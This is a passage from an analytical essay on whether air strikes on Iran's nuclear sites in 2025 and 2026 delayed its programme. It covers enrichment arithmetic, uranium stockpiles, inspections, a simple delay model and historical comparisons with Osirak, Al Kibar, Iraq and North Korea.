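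Trump's claim was weaker still, since nobody could have examined the sites in the few hours before he made it. When the DIA report leaked, his press secretary replied that everyone knows what happens when 14 such bombs land perfectly on their targets. The press secretary was inferring the damage from the force used, without accounting for the rock between the bombs and the halls. Caine was more careful, reporting that the bombs had hit where they were meant to and exploded as designed. He left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies because the military does not "grade our own homework".

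Fordow had seemed the hardest site to destroy, but by the July review it was the one whose destruction American officials were surest of, because they had studied it for so long. The congressional aide saw no reason to doubt that the bombs had also destroyed the underground halls at Natanz, but said the intelligence there was thinner. The difference between counting one site destroyed and counting three may therefore partly reflect how much officials knew about each site. Even at Fordow, the aide could not rule out that Iran had moved the centrifuges before the attack, which would mean it was "back in business."

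### Why damage underground is hard to judge

Satellite images show craters, scorched ground and collapsed entrances, but not how deep a bomb went, whether the blast reached the centrifuges or whether any were still there. Damage from a penetrating bomb is even harder to assess because the bomb is designed to do its damage below ground and may leave only a small hole at the surface. For that reason, analysts at first missed the Israeli hits on the halls at Natanz.

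Earlier experience is also a reason for caution. After American aircraft bombed cave complexes in Afghanistan, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency needed specialists on the ground to find out how well the strikes had worked. James Tegnelia, then the agency's head, told a Senate panel after those inspections that the country had "not progressed as much as we had initially believed" against such targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Facing the Hard Truth*).

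Nobody could do the same in Iran, where a law that took effect in early July barred cooperation with the IAEA until Iran received assurances about the security of its sites and scientists. That left spies, intercepted messages and Iran's own statements. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the attacks had achieved nothing significant, but a foreign ministry spokesman called the installations "badly damaged". Intercepted messages are not much more reliable, because Iranian officials may not have known the state of the halls or may have received misleading reports from subordinates.

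Iran's next steps offered some evidence about the damage. By late July, CSIS analysts could see crews at Fordow filling craters and building roads, but no rush to restart enrichment. That could mean the plant was full of broken centrifuges, that it still worked but its tunnels were blocked, or that the government had decided to wait.

An attacker who cannot confirm the damage can keep bombing. According to Misra's *US strikes destroyed only one of three Iranian nuclear sites* (2025), Trump had turned down a military plan for several weeks of wider strikes. By mid-July the American and Israeli governments were discussing whether to attack the two less damaged sites again, and in 2026 they went back to war with Iran, as Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) documents.

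## Have the strikes on Iran stopped its nuclear programme?

As far as outsiders can tell, Iran has enriched no uranium since June 2025, and it has lost most of the plants it would need to make a bomb. But despite the war that began in February 2026, it probably still has enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons, and no inspector has checked on that uranium since the June 2025 bombing.

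### What Iran lost and what it kept

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Two were at Natanz, where Iran had installed more than 19,000 centrifuges, and the third was Fordow. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) reports that satellite images show damage to the centrifuge factory and the destruction of the plants that prepared natural uranium for enrichment and made uranium metal. Iran would need a new metal plant to turn its stock of uranium hexafluoride into bomb cores.

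Iran had repaired little of this by August 2026. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reports that the above-ground centrifuge factories were still in ruins and that satellite images showed no sign of renewed enrichment. But satellites can easily miss a small centrifuge plant. Just before the 2026 war, the IAEA noticed activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not determine its purpose without entering the sites, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

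Iran still has most of its experience with centrifuges, despite Israel's killing of nuclear scientists, and may still have some of the machines. The Israeli commentator Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, reports that in autumn 2025 Iran began collecting intact and lightly damaged machines from the bombed sites. Most importantly, Iran kept its uranium, which the IAEA estimates at 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

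### Why the uranium matters more than the halls

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. A plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns it into P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of depleted waste, called tails. If x is the share of uranium-235 in each, the work is:

W = P·V(x of product) + T·V(x of tails) − F·V(x of feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

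Suppose Iran wants 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium, starts from 60% material and leaves tails at 20%. Balancing the uranium-235 gives a feed of F = (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.75 kg and tails of T = 0.75 kg. The separative work is then 1.758 + 0.75 × 0.832 − 1.75 × 0.081, or about 2.24 units. Starting from natural uranium and leaving tails at 0.3%, the same formula gives about 193 units.

The table extends this to 27.8 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. The last row assumes a small plant of 100 centrifuges, each doing five units of enrichment work a year.

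| | From natural uranium | From 60% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Feed for 1 kg at 90% | 218 kg | 1.75 kg |
| Separative work for 1 kg | 193 units | 2.24 units |
| Feed for one significant quantity | about 6,060 kg | about 49 kg |
| Separative work for one significant quantity | about 5,360 units | about 62 units |
| Time in a 100-centrifuge plant | nearly 11 years | about 45 days |

The gap is so wide because natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, and most of the work of enrichment goes into removing it. By the time uranium reaches 60%, nearly 99% of that work has been done. The whole stock would yield about 252 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or nine significant quantities, and leave 189 kg of 20% material that Iran could enrich again. Rafael Grossi of the IAEA says the stock could make up to ten bombs.

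A hundred centrifuges are about half a percent of the number Iran had installed at Natanz. If an attacker had destroyed 99% of the centrifuges there, the rest could still have made enough material for a bomb in a couple of months, provided that Iran could reach its uranium. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, similarly estimates that about 100 advanced centrifuges could do this "within weeks", according to Ynetnews.

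### Where the uranium is

Iran seems to have put much of its highly enriched uranium out of reach before the strikes began. A satellite picture from early June 2025 shows a lorry carrying 18 blue barrels towards the tunnels at Isfahan. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Risky commando plan to seize Iran's uranium came at Trump's request* reports that the Institute for Science and International Security thought cylinders of highly enriched uranium were "the best match" for the load. The cylinders are about the size of a diver's air tank.

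Estimates of how much highly enriched uranium is at Isfahan differ. In March 2026 Grossi put it at around 200 kg, according to Bertrand, Cohen and colleagues in *Capturing Iran's highly enriched uranium would require a large US ground force*, while other reports quote him as saying "more than half" of the stock, which would be at least 220 kg. The Institute estimates that 265 to 287 kg is at Isfahan, with perhaps another 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. All these estimates are inferred from what inspectors saw before the war and from satellite images taken since.

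Whether Iran can reach the uranium is just as uncertain. Two of Bertrand and colleagues' sources said that Iranian crews had spent months clearing rubble and could reach the uranium. Grossi said later in March that rubble still blocked the storage area, and that the agency had seen perhaps a car or a truck there but no bulldozers. In February the agency had told Iran that it could see regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance (IAEA (2026)). These reports could all be true if Iran had opened the mouth of the tunnel but not the storage area further in. American intelligence agencies reportedly think there is a narrow way through. The cylinders are small enough to carry out without heavy equipment once the way is clear, so the absence of bulldozers is not very reassuring.

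### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, after several rounds of nuclear talks failed. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields. The US government gave the nuclear programme as a reason for the war, but CSIS's *Trump May Seize Iran's Nuclear Stockpile* points out that the 2025 strikes had left few nuclear targets worth bombing.

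Most of the new attacks therefore fell elsewhere. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that by the end of March the attackers had struck Natanz twice and avoided damaging Fordow and Isfahan further. At Natanz they hit the entrances to the underground halls, which analysts read as an attempt to seal in the plant and any uranium there. Later strikes near Fordow mainly hit air defences and a research centre.

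Bombs still could not reach the Isfahan tunnels, which Grossi has said are more than 300 feet (about 90 metres) deep. Fordow is almost as deep, but the American bombs of June 2025 entered through its ventilation shafts. Isfahan has no such openings, according to Bertrand and colleagues' sources. Air strikes could close the tunnels again, but the uranium would remain intact and someone could later dig it out.

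### The plan to seize it

President Trump asked the Pentagon for a plan to take the uranium by force and received one in late March. The Philadelphia Inquirer's sources described a plan to fly excavators into Iran and build a runway from which cargo planes could carry the uranium away. Former officials said aircraft would probably attack nearby defences first, and paratroopers might then seize the ground around the site. Engineers would lay the runway while other crews dug down to the tunnels. Commandos with saws, blowtorches and breathing equipment would cut their way in and bring out the cylinders.

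Estimates of the time needed ranged from weeks to several months, and hundreds or even thousands of troops would be at risk of attack throughout. The transport planes would be slow and exposed. Iran might have laid booby traps, and Grossi said it might have placed decoys among the cylinders. A leaking cylinder could poison the people handling it. A former official said only a few dozen American troops are probably trained to recover nuclear material behind enemy lines.

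CSIS compared removing Iran's uranium with Project Sapphire, in which the United States took about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994. That took months of planning and more than six weeks on the ground, even though Kazakhstan was helping and there was no fighting. Iran's material would be simpler to pack, because it is probably all in one chemical form and already in transport cylinders. Despite the difficulties, CSIS thought removing Iran's uranium deserved serious consideration, because a collapse of the Iranian government could leave it unguarded.

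Even if the plan had succeeded at Isfahan, Iran might still have had enough 60% uranium elsewhere for three or four bombs, along with more than eight tonnes of low-enriched uranium, according to PISM. The plan also depended on knowing where the cylinders were. The retired general Joseph Votel thought it would be best to recover them after a ceasefire, with IAEA staff present.

A ceasefire took effect in early April, before the United States had tried to seize the uranium. In June Trump said that Iran had agreed to let Americans help dig it out once the war was over (Yang's *Trump says US, Iran to jointly dig out Iran's buried nuclear material* (2026)). About a week later, he reportedly accepted another possibility, diluting the uranium inside Iran under UN inspectors (Sputnik's *Trump Agrees to In-Country Dilution of Iran's Enriched Uranium* (2026), citing Axios). Iran had suggested dilution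 before the war.

Diluting Iran's 60% enriched uranium to 5% would undo much of the advantage it gives. Making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium would then take about 43 separative work units (with tails at 0.7%), nearly 20 times as much work as starting from 60% material.

On 17 June the two governments signed a preliminary agreement under which Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was. Grossi said any Iranian pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026)). By 21 July Trump was announcing heavier strikes on Iran. In early November he said indirect talks about the buried uranium were continuing, according to RIA Novosti's *США продолжают переговоры с Ираном по обогащенному урану, заявил Трамп* (2026). No one has announced that any of the uranium has been removed or diluted.

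### Pickaxe Mountain

If Iran recovers its uranium, it will need somewhere to enrich it. Israel and the United States worry most about Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about 2 km south of Natanz. Iran announced it in 2020 as an underground centrifuge assembly plant, after suspected Israeli sabotage of a workshop on the surface. It could also house an enrichment plant, or replacements for the metal and conversion plants destroyed at Isfahan. The IAEA has asked for information about the site and access to it, but Iran has reportedly never replied.

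The tunnels run under granite, but their depth is uncertain. The common estimate of 80 to 100 metres is based on how much rock crews have dug out. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* explains that this is a poor guide to depth, since a tunnel produces as much rubble whether it runs up, down or level. The Wall Street Journal has reported 100 to 135 metres, according to Ben-Yishai. At any of these depths, the heaviest American bomb probably could not reach the halls unless it hit a weak point.

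Construction there sped up sharply in 2026. CSIS analysts compared six years of satellite radar images, which show where vehicles and building work have changed the ground, and found that activity on the site's roads was highest in 2026. Crews laid concrete on the roads, strengthened the tunnel entrances and cleared away excavated rock, so they had probably moved from digging tunnels to fitting them out. The work continued after the June agreement.

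It is less clear that the 2025 bombing prompted this. In *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso found that work up to September 2025 was in line with what Iran had been doing before the war, although CSIS saw a faster pace that autumn. In the radar record, the clear surge starts in January 2026, before the second war began.

*What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Israel believes Iran has moved advanced centrifuges and some of its enriched uranium into the mountain. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the claim about centrifuges. It doubted that the site was ready to enrich uranium, because building work was constant, security had not tightened and the only visible vehicles were for construction. Centrifuges could still be in storage there, and 100 of them would not take up much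 room.

Neither Israel nor the United States attacked Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025, when it was empty or nearly empty and nobody had established its purpose. According to Ben-Yishai, they later held back because they needed proof of nuclear activity, more penetrating bombs and targeting accurate to within metres. American planners knew where Fordow's ventilation shafts were, but nobody has publicly identified similar shafts at Pickaxe Mountain, and Iran has had time to learn from the attack on Fordow. The tunnel entrances there also bend in a U shape, which weakens a blast and stops a missile from flying straight in.

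The United States may have been working on the problem. The Pentagon announced a contract for urgent work at a tunnel site in New Mexico the day before the 2026 war began, according to TWZ's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (2026). CNN's sources linked the work to Iran's deepest facilities, though CNN could not confirm that the planned test had taken place. A successor to the current bomb will be at the prototype stage until late 2028. In the meantime, the practical option is to collapse the entrances, as American missiles did at Isfahan, and hit them again whenever Iran starts digging them out.

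Waiting can also help the attackers. Albright and colleagues point out that Iran would expose its surviving equipment and uranium to attack on the way if it gathered them in a mountain that foreign satellites watch closely. But the attackers would have to notice the move. In September 2026 Trump said that the United States might hit the site "very soon", but no strike had been reported by early December.

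### The plant that inspectors never saw

Iran has another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which may never have operated. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the agency cancelled when Israel began bombing that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, 17 months later, the agency told its members it did not know the plant's exact location or whether there was nuclear material inside. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels.

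If Israel had attacked a few days later, inspectors might have seen how far construction had progressed and whether any centrifuges were installed. Iran is responsible for the delay since then. The agency asked again in February 2026 to examine the plant, but Iran has still not let it in or shown it the plans.

Inspections of Iran's undamaged sites recovered for a while and then almost stopped. In November 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of these sites. In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, they visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. They have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, so by November 2026 it had missed about 17 in a row.

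Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call Iran's refusal "stonewalling" and point to Grossi's view that there is no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran understandably fears that inspectors' findings could help someone choose targets, but if it has nothing to hide at the bombed sites, it would also gain a good deal by letting inspectors see them.

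Inspectors were already checking Iran's uranium stock when the attacks began. The bombing ended those checks and gave no one the power to restore them, whereas the 1991 war gave inspectors in Iraq far wider powers than they had before.

### How long would a bomb take?

Published estimates range from weeks to two years, partly because they measure different things. PISM collected the table's 2025 estimates, and Ynetnews collected the two from 2026.

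| Source | Time | What Iran would have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association, 2026 | Weeks | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, if it can reach its stock and has about 100 advanced centrifuges |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, 2025 | 3–4 months | Restored nuclear capabilities |
| Some non-governmental experts, 2025 | 8–12 months | A first warhead |
| James Acton, Carnegie Endowment, 2026 | Under a year, perhaps well under | A bomb |
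| CIA, 2025 | At least 12–24 months | A first warhead |

These figures estimate how long Iran would need once it tried, so the lack of a known bomb since June 2025 does not show that the shorter estimates were wrong. They also depend on how much equipment survives. The Arms Control Association's figure leaves out the time needed to recover the uranium, set up a secret plant and build the weapon.

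Enrichment may no longer be the slowest step in building a bomb. Iran would still have to make the metal parts and assemble a working device. Without its known metal plant, making the metal would probably take longer than the one to three weeks the IAEA estimates. But a replacement plant for a few dozen kilograms could be small and easy to hide.

Iran could also build a bomb without centrifuges, by using its 60% uranium as it is. CSIS notes that uranium at this level can produce a nuclear explosion in a crude device, which would be too big for a missile but might fit in a lorry. Iran would still need to turn the uranium into metal. Acton's estimate of less than a year therefore seems reasonable if Iran can reach its stockpile, but too short if the cylinders really are sealed in.

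### The case that the strikes worked

Supporters of the strikes can cite considerable evidence that they set Iran's programme back. Before June 2025 Iran was running thousands of centrifuges and adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. PISM judges that it could then have made the cores for eight or nine devices within a few months of deciding to. Iran now has no enrichment plant known to be working and no known way to make uranium metal. Grossi, who has often warned about what remains, says the strikes "really rolled back the program significantly".

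Iran also seems to be in no hurry to retrieve the uranium. As of August 2026, satellite pictures showed no attempt to do so. PISM suggests that Iran's leaders consider recovery difficult and not worth provoking another attack. If so, the threat of further bombing is helping to deter Iran from recovering uranium that the strikes could not destroy.

That protection lasts only while the United States and Israel keep watching and remain willing to strike, and CSIS considers bombing Iran every few months unsustainable. It also depends on the uranium being where they think it is. The protection would fail if Iran moved about 50 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for one bomb, without being noticed.

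The strikes may not be the reason Iran has no bomb. Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had decided not to resume work on a weapon and was content with being able to build one. If so, Iran might have had no bomb in December 2026 even without the attacks, and inspectors would still have been checking its uranium. But if the agencies were wrong, the strikes may have prevented Iran from quickly building a weapon.

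The strikes have increased the time Iran would need to build a bomb, probably by months and perhaps by a year or two, but Iran still has the means to build one. Removing or diluting its 60% enriched uranium would now delay a bomb more than another raid on the enrichment halls at Natanz would, but that would require either Iran's consent or troops on the ground.

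## When do strikes delay a programme, and when do they speed it up?

Iraq put far more people and money into getting a bomb after Israel destroyed its reactor in 1981. Syria seems to have given up after losing its reactor in 2007, and Iran has so far rebuilt little of what it lost in 2025. Political scientists have looked for a pattern in these responses, but they have few strikes to study, and attackers do not choose their targets at random.

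### What the comparative research found

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied when states attack nuclear programmes. They listed every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted a state as having seriously considered a strike only if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised an attack that never took place, asked another country to join one, or argued for one in private.

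Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if its foreign-policy interests were far from their own. The estimated effect of past conflict is nearly three times its standard error (2.845 against 1.006), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. Fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not seem to deter states.

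A companion study by the same two authors examines whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The peacetime finding depends on only two raids, Osirak and Al Kibar, and scholars dispute whether the Osirak raid gained any time.

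The wartime attacks had different aims. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes repeated Allied attacks on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear project. A commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943 aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs and set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s were part of a campaign against Iranian industry, so they are weak evidence about how to stop a weapons programme.

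Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their results to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012). They thought an attack was less likely than the news suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of overt war with Iran. Israel did attack in 2025, contrary to their forecast, but open conflict came first, as they had suggested it probably would. Israel had struck Iranian air defences in April and October 2024, according to the Washington Institute.

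They also expected an attack to achieve little, since Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had the engineers to rebuild quickly. The first two points have held up fairly well, but so far the third has not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* reports that after June 2025 Iran quickly repaired several missile sites but made slower progress at nuclear ones. Centrifuge plants may be harder to repair, but Iran's leaders may also have held back for fear of another attack.

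### A simple model

Suppose a state needs R more years to build a bomb at its present pace. A strike adds d years of work, and the state then works m times as hard, getting through the work m times as fast. It now needs (R + d)/m years instead of R, so:

delay = (R + d)/m − R

The strike delays the bomb only if m is below 1 + d/R. If m is above that, the state gets its bomb sooner than it would have without the attack.

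The table shows two invented cases. In the early strike, the state is ten years from a bomb and loses a reactor that takes five years to replace. In the late strike, it is one year away and loses equipment that takes a year to replace.

| Pace after the strike (m) | Early strike (R = 10, d = 5) | Late strike (R = 1, d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | Bomb 5 years later | Bomb 1 year later |
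| 1.25 | 2 years later | About 7 months later |
| 1.5 | No change | 4 months later |
| 2 | 2½ years sooner | No change |
| 3 | 5 years sooner | 4 months sooner |

An early strike has more to gain and more to lose than a late one, because any extra effort that follows has many years to take effect. If d were the same in both cases, the late strike would be safer. But d is usually larger early on, which may explain why the companion study found that the attacks that worked came well before a bomb was close. A state whose programme consists of one foreign-built reactor may lose most of a decade, while a state that makes its own centrifuges loses the ones the bombs hit and can build more.

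Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who found that the Osirak raid both provoked and slowed Iraq, adds a political reason why a programme's stage matters in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A state at an early stage has spent little, and it may decide that starting again is too expensive or be unable to find a willing supplier. A state with an advanced programme is more likely to rebuild because it has already sunk money into the programme and has officials whose careers depend on it. She expects mixed results for programmes between these stages.

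Nobody can directly observe m, the factor by which progress speeds up. Reiter's figures imply that the staff of Iraq's programme grew about 18-fold and its budget about 25-fold. If progress had also sped up 18-fold, the state in the early example would have had its bomb in ten months. Iraq still had none after ten years, so m must have been far lower. Its calutrons kept breaking down, and their performance did not improve in proportion to the budget.

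m can also fall below 1, if the strike frightens the leadership, kills key staff or scares off a supplier. France's decision not to rebuild Osirak is an example of the last. Syria's m after 2007 looks close to zero.

The formula does not work when a state has not decided to build a bomb. R then has no fixed value, because the state may never finish at its present pace. A strike that provokes the decision can only bring a bomb closer. Braut-Hegghammer worried in 2011 that Iran was in this position, able to make fissile material but without agreement among its leaders to build a weapon. Before the strikes of June 2025, American intelligence agencies still thought Iran had not decided to build one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) points out that being close to a bomb can deter enemies, who may fear that an attack would make the state rush to build one, but can also invite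 a preventive attack. Iran's closeness to a bomb did not deter Israel or the United States from striking it in 2025.

It is still unclear what Iran's leaders concluded from the strikes. 19FortyFive's *History Unlearned?* predicted that Iran would speed up its pursuit of a bomb. *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* (Eisenstadt 2025) noted that risk too, but argued that the strikes could also help Iranians who want to keep the option of a bomb without building one. The lack of visible rebuilding fits the second possibility better, though a secret effort would look the same from outside.

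### Repeated strikes, bargaining and regime change

The model leaves out repeated strikes. If the attacker strikes every T years, the state completes mT years of work between strikes, so it makes no net progress as long as each strike adds at least that much work (d ≥ mT). If each strike adds a year of work and the state works twice as fast, the attacker has to strike at least every six months. It has to strike more often as the state learns to disperse and bury its facilities, because each strike then destroys less.

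Sabotage can also slow a programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Natanz and made their rotors speed up and slow down until some failed. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran soon replaced them, and its output of low-enriched uranium kept rising in 2010, although the worm may have slowed the plant's expansion. So d was small, but m probably rose less than it would have after an air raid, since Iran's engineers at first had reason to blame their own unreliable machines.

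A strike can also change what the two sides are willing to agree to. It may push the target into a deal, or convince its leaders that only a bomb will keep them safe. A change of government can make all of this irrelevant, as when Bashar al-Assad's fall gave inspectors the access to Syria's nuclear sites that he had refused them for years. But attackers cannot count on such a change. An article in War on the Rocks expected Iran's government to adapt to strikes rather than collapse quickly, and the government did outlast the killing of its supreme leader.

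### What separates the four cases

| Case | Force | Intelligence | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Eight F-16s with ordinary bombs, plus escorts | Public site that inspectors visited | Weeks or months before start-up, years before a possible bomb | Reactor never rebuilt; secret enrichment programme followed |
| Iraq, 1991 | Air campaign within a larger war | Two nuclear sites on the first target list; inspectors later found 21 | Perhaps six months to a year before one crude device | Bombing interrupted the work; inspectors dismantled the programme |
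| Al Kibar, 2007 | Eight aircraft with about 17 tons of explosives | Secret site, identified from stolen photographs | About two months before start-up, by Israel's estimate | Reactor destroyed; no known replacement |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Israeli air campaign, 14 of the heaviest American bombs, then a second war | Main plants well known; location of the uranium uncertain | Uranium already at 60%, but no known decision to build a bomb | No known enrichment since; uranium stock unverified |

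Osirak and Al Kibar were easy to destroy because everything was in one place, but Iraq responded with a much larger effort and Syria apparently did not. The stage of the programme cannot explain this difference, since each was a single reactor that had not started operating and depended on foreign help. 19FortyFive says that the most effective strikes hit early-stage programmes and cites Al Kibar, but it groups Osirak with attacks on advanced or dispersed programmes, which is hard to defend.

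A more likely explanation is that Iraq could switch to an enrichment method that its own workshops could copy, whereas Syria had relied on North Korea for the hardest work. Dependence on foreign help therefore makes a strike more effective only if the target has no domestic alternative, and Iran had already built one before anyone bombed it.

In Iran, surviving material matters even more than surviving skill. Iran already had uranium enriched to 60%, so destroying the centrifuges added far less to the time it would need to build a first bomb than to the time it would need to build an arsenal.

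Iraq after 1991 is the only case in which inspectors continued the work that bombing had begun, and the only one in which outsiders can show in detail how a large programme ended. Ending it took a lost war and an embargo. The United States also fired cruise missiles at a plant at Zaafaraniyah in January 1993, to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors, and bombed Iraq with Britain in December 1998, hitting only one site relevant to nuclear work. Fuhrmann writes that the 1993 attack significantly curtailed the calutron programme, but that seems doubtful because inspectors had finished most of their demolition work two months earlier.

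The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* concludes from Iran's case that air wars alone cannot eliminate a nuclear programme. The strike on Syria's Al Kibar reactor looks like an exception, but Syria had no other known route to a bomb.

### The strikes that governments rejected

Most of the evidence so far comes from programmes that were attacked, but governments have also considered or planned strikes that they didn't carry out. Fuhrmann records that John F. Kennedy's administration considered bombing China's nuclear plants, even with tactical nuclear weapons, and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. China went on to test a bomb in 1964. India considered several times in the 1980s whether to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Indira Gandhi approved a plan that was dropped at the last minute, after which Pakistan also acquired nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the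 United States declined a Soviet request to help attack a South African plant, and South Africa built nuclear weapons that it later gave up.

Compared with these, the strikes look successful, since neither Iraq nor Syria ever got a bomb and Iran has no known one. But attackers tend to avoid the hardest targets. Washington held back against China partly because it thought the military consequences would be too serious, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. This is hard to reconcile with the statistical finding that such fears make no difference. The fears may matter mainly when a government that has seriously considered a strike decides whether to order it, and there are few such decisions to analyse.

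The evidence is also biased in the other direction. States attack enemies they have fought before, and those enemies may want a bomb more than most states do. A strike that fails to stop one of them might have stopped a less determined state.

The decision to strike can also depend on the leader as well as the target, however. In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark argues from archival studies that individual leaders' beliefs best explain when governments prefer preventive force. Al Kibar partly fits this argument. George W. Bush and Ehud Olmert had the same intelligence about the reactor, and only Olmert bombed it, though Israel also had more to fear from it. The more such decisions depend on who is in office, the fairer it is to compare the programmes that were bombed with those that were not.

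Comparisons that favour diplomacy also have a selection problem. *Military strikes won't keep Iran from becoming a nuclear state; diplomacy will* (Collins, 2025) credits diplomacy with ending six nuclear programmes since 1970, in Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, and finds no clear success for force. Four of these countries were American allies that Washington would not have bombed, and they were open to American pressure in a way that Iraq and Iran were not.

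### North Korea in 1994

The United States came closest to bombing North Korea in June 1994. North Korea had unloaded fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon and could have extracted enough plutonium from them for five or six bombs within months. The defence secretary, William Perry, had already ordered a plan for an air strike. Ashton Carter, who had worked on the plan as an assistant secretary of defence, told the Senate in *Three Crises with North Korea* (2003) that the Pentagon was very confident it could destroy the reactor, entomb the plutonium and wreck the rest of the complex. He expected the strike to set North Korea back many years.

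The planners were also confident that they could bomb such a reactor while it was running without sending radioactive material downwind. Nobody has tested this, but if they were right, Israel's deadlines at Osirak and Al Kibar may have been less firm than they seemed.

The plan was meant to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to the negotiating table. "No one thought that this would stop the North Korean nuclear weapons program," said Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, in the Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025).

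The main obstacle to a strike was the war that might follow. North Korea had about a million soldiers near the border and thousands of guns aimed at Seoul. Ashton Carter told FRONTLINE's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* (2003) that the Pentagon expected "many, many tens of thousands of deaths", though he thought the risk worth running. South Korea's defence minister had warned Perry in April that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to records published by the National Security Archive (2014).

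On 16 June, while Perry was briefing President Bill Clinton on the military options, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang with the outline of a deal. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors verified the freeze, which lasted eight years.

The model allows a rough comparison between the freeze and the strike. Suppose North Korea was six months from having the plutonium in the rods, the strike added five years (the low end of Scott Kemp's estimate for building a small reactor), and North Korea then worked at twice its old pace. The delay would have been (0.5 + 5)/2 − 0.5, or 2¼ years. The strike would have matched the freeze's eight years only if North Korea had worked at less than two-thirds of its old pace after the bombing. If rebuilding had taken ten years instead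 of five, the strike would have matched the freeze even if North Korea had worked at up to 1.2 times its old pace. These numbers are illustrative, but under most plausible assumptions the freeze delayed the programme at least as long as the strike would have, and it did so without a war.

It also stopped the programme from growing. Ashton Carter estimated in 2003 that North Korea could otherwise have had about fifty bombs' worth of plutonium by then. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* adds that two larger reactors and a second reprocessing line, then under construction, would have allowed up to 30 more bombs a year.

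But the freeze left the rods and the reactor intact. When the agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and by early 2003 it was taking the rods away by lorry. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. A successful strike would have made the rods hard to recover, but it would not have destroyed the plutonium that North Korea had extracted around 1989, which was hidden in an unknown location and was possibly enough for one or two bombs. A strike also would not have prevented the secret uranium enrichment programme that North Korea pursued during the freeze, and it might have given North Korea reason to start that programme sooner.

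North Korea is weaker evidence for striking than a simple count suggests. It built nuclear weapons after nobody struck its nuclear facilities, but the United States held back largely because North Korea could have devastated Seoul with conventional weapons. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 could have done comparable damage to Israel.

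## Do these strikes count as enforcement of a rule?

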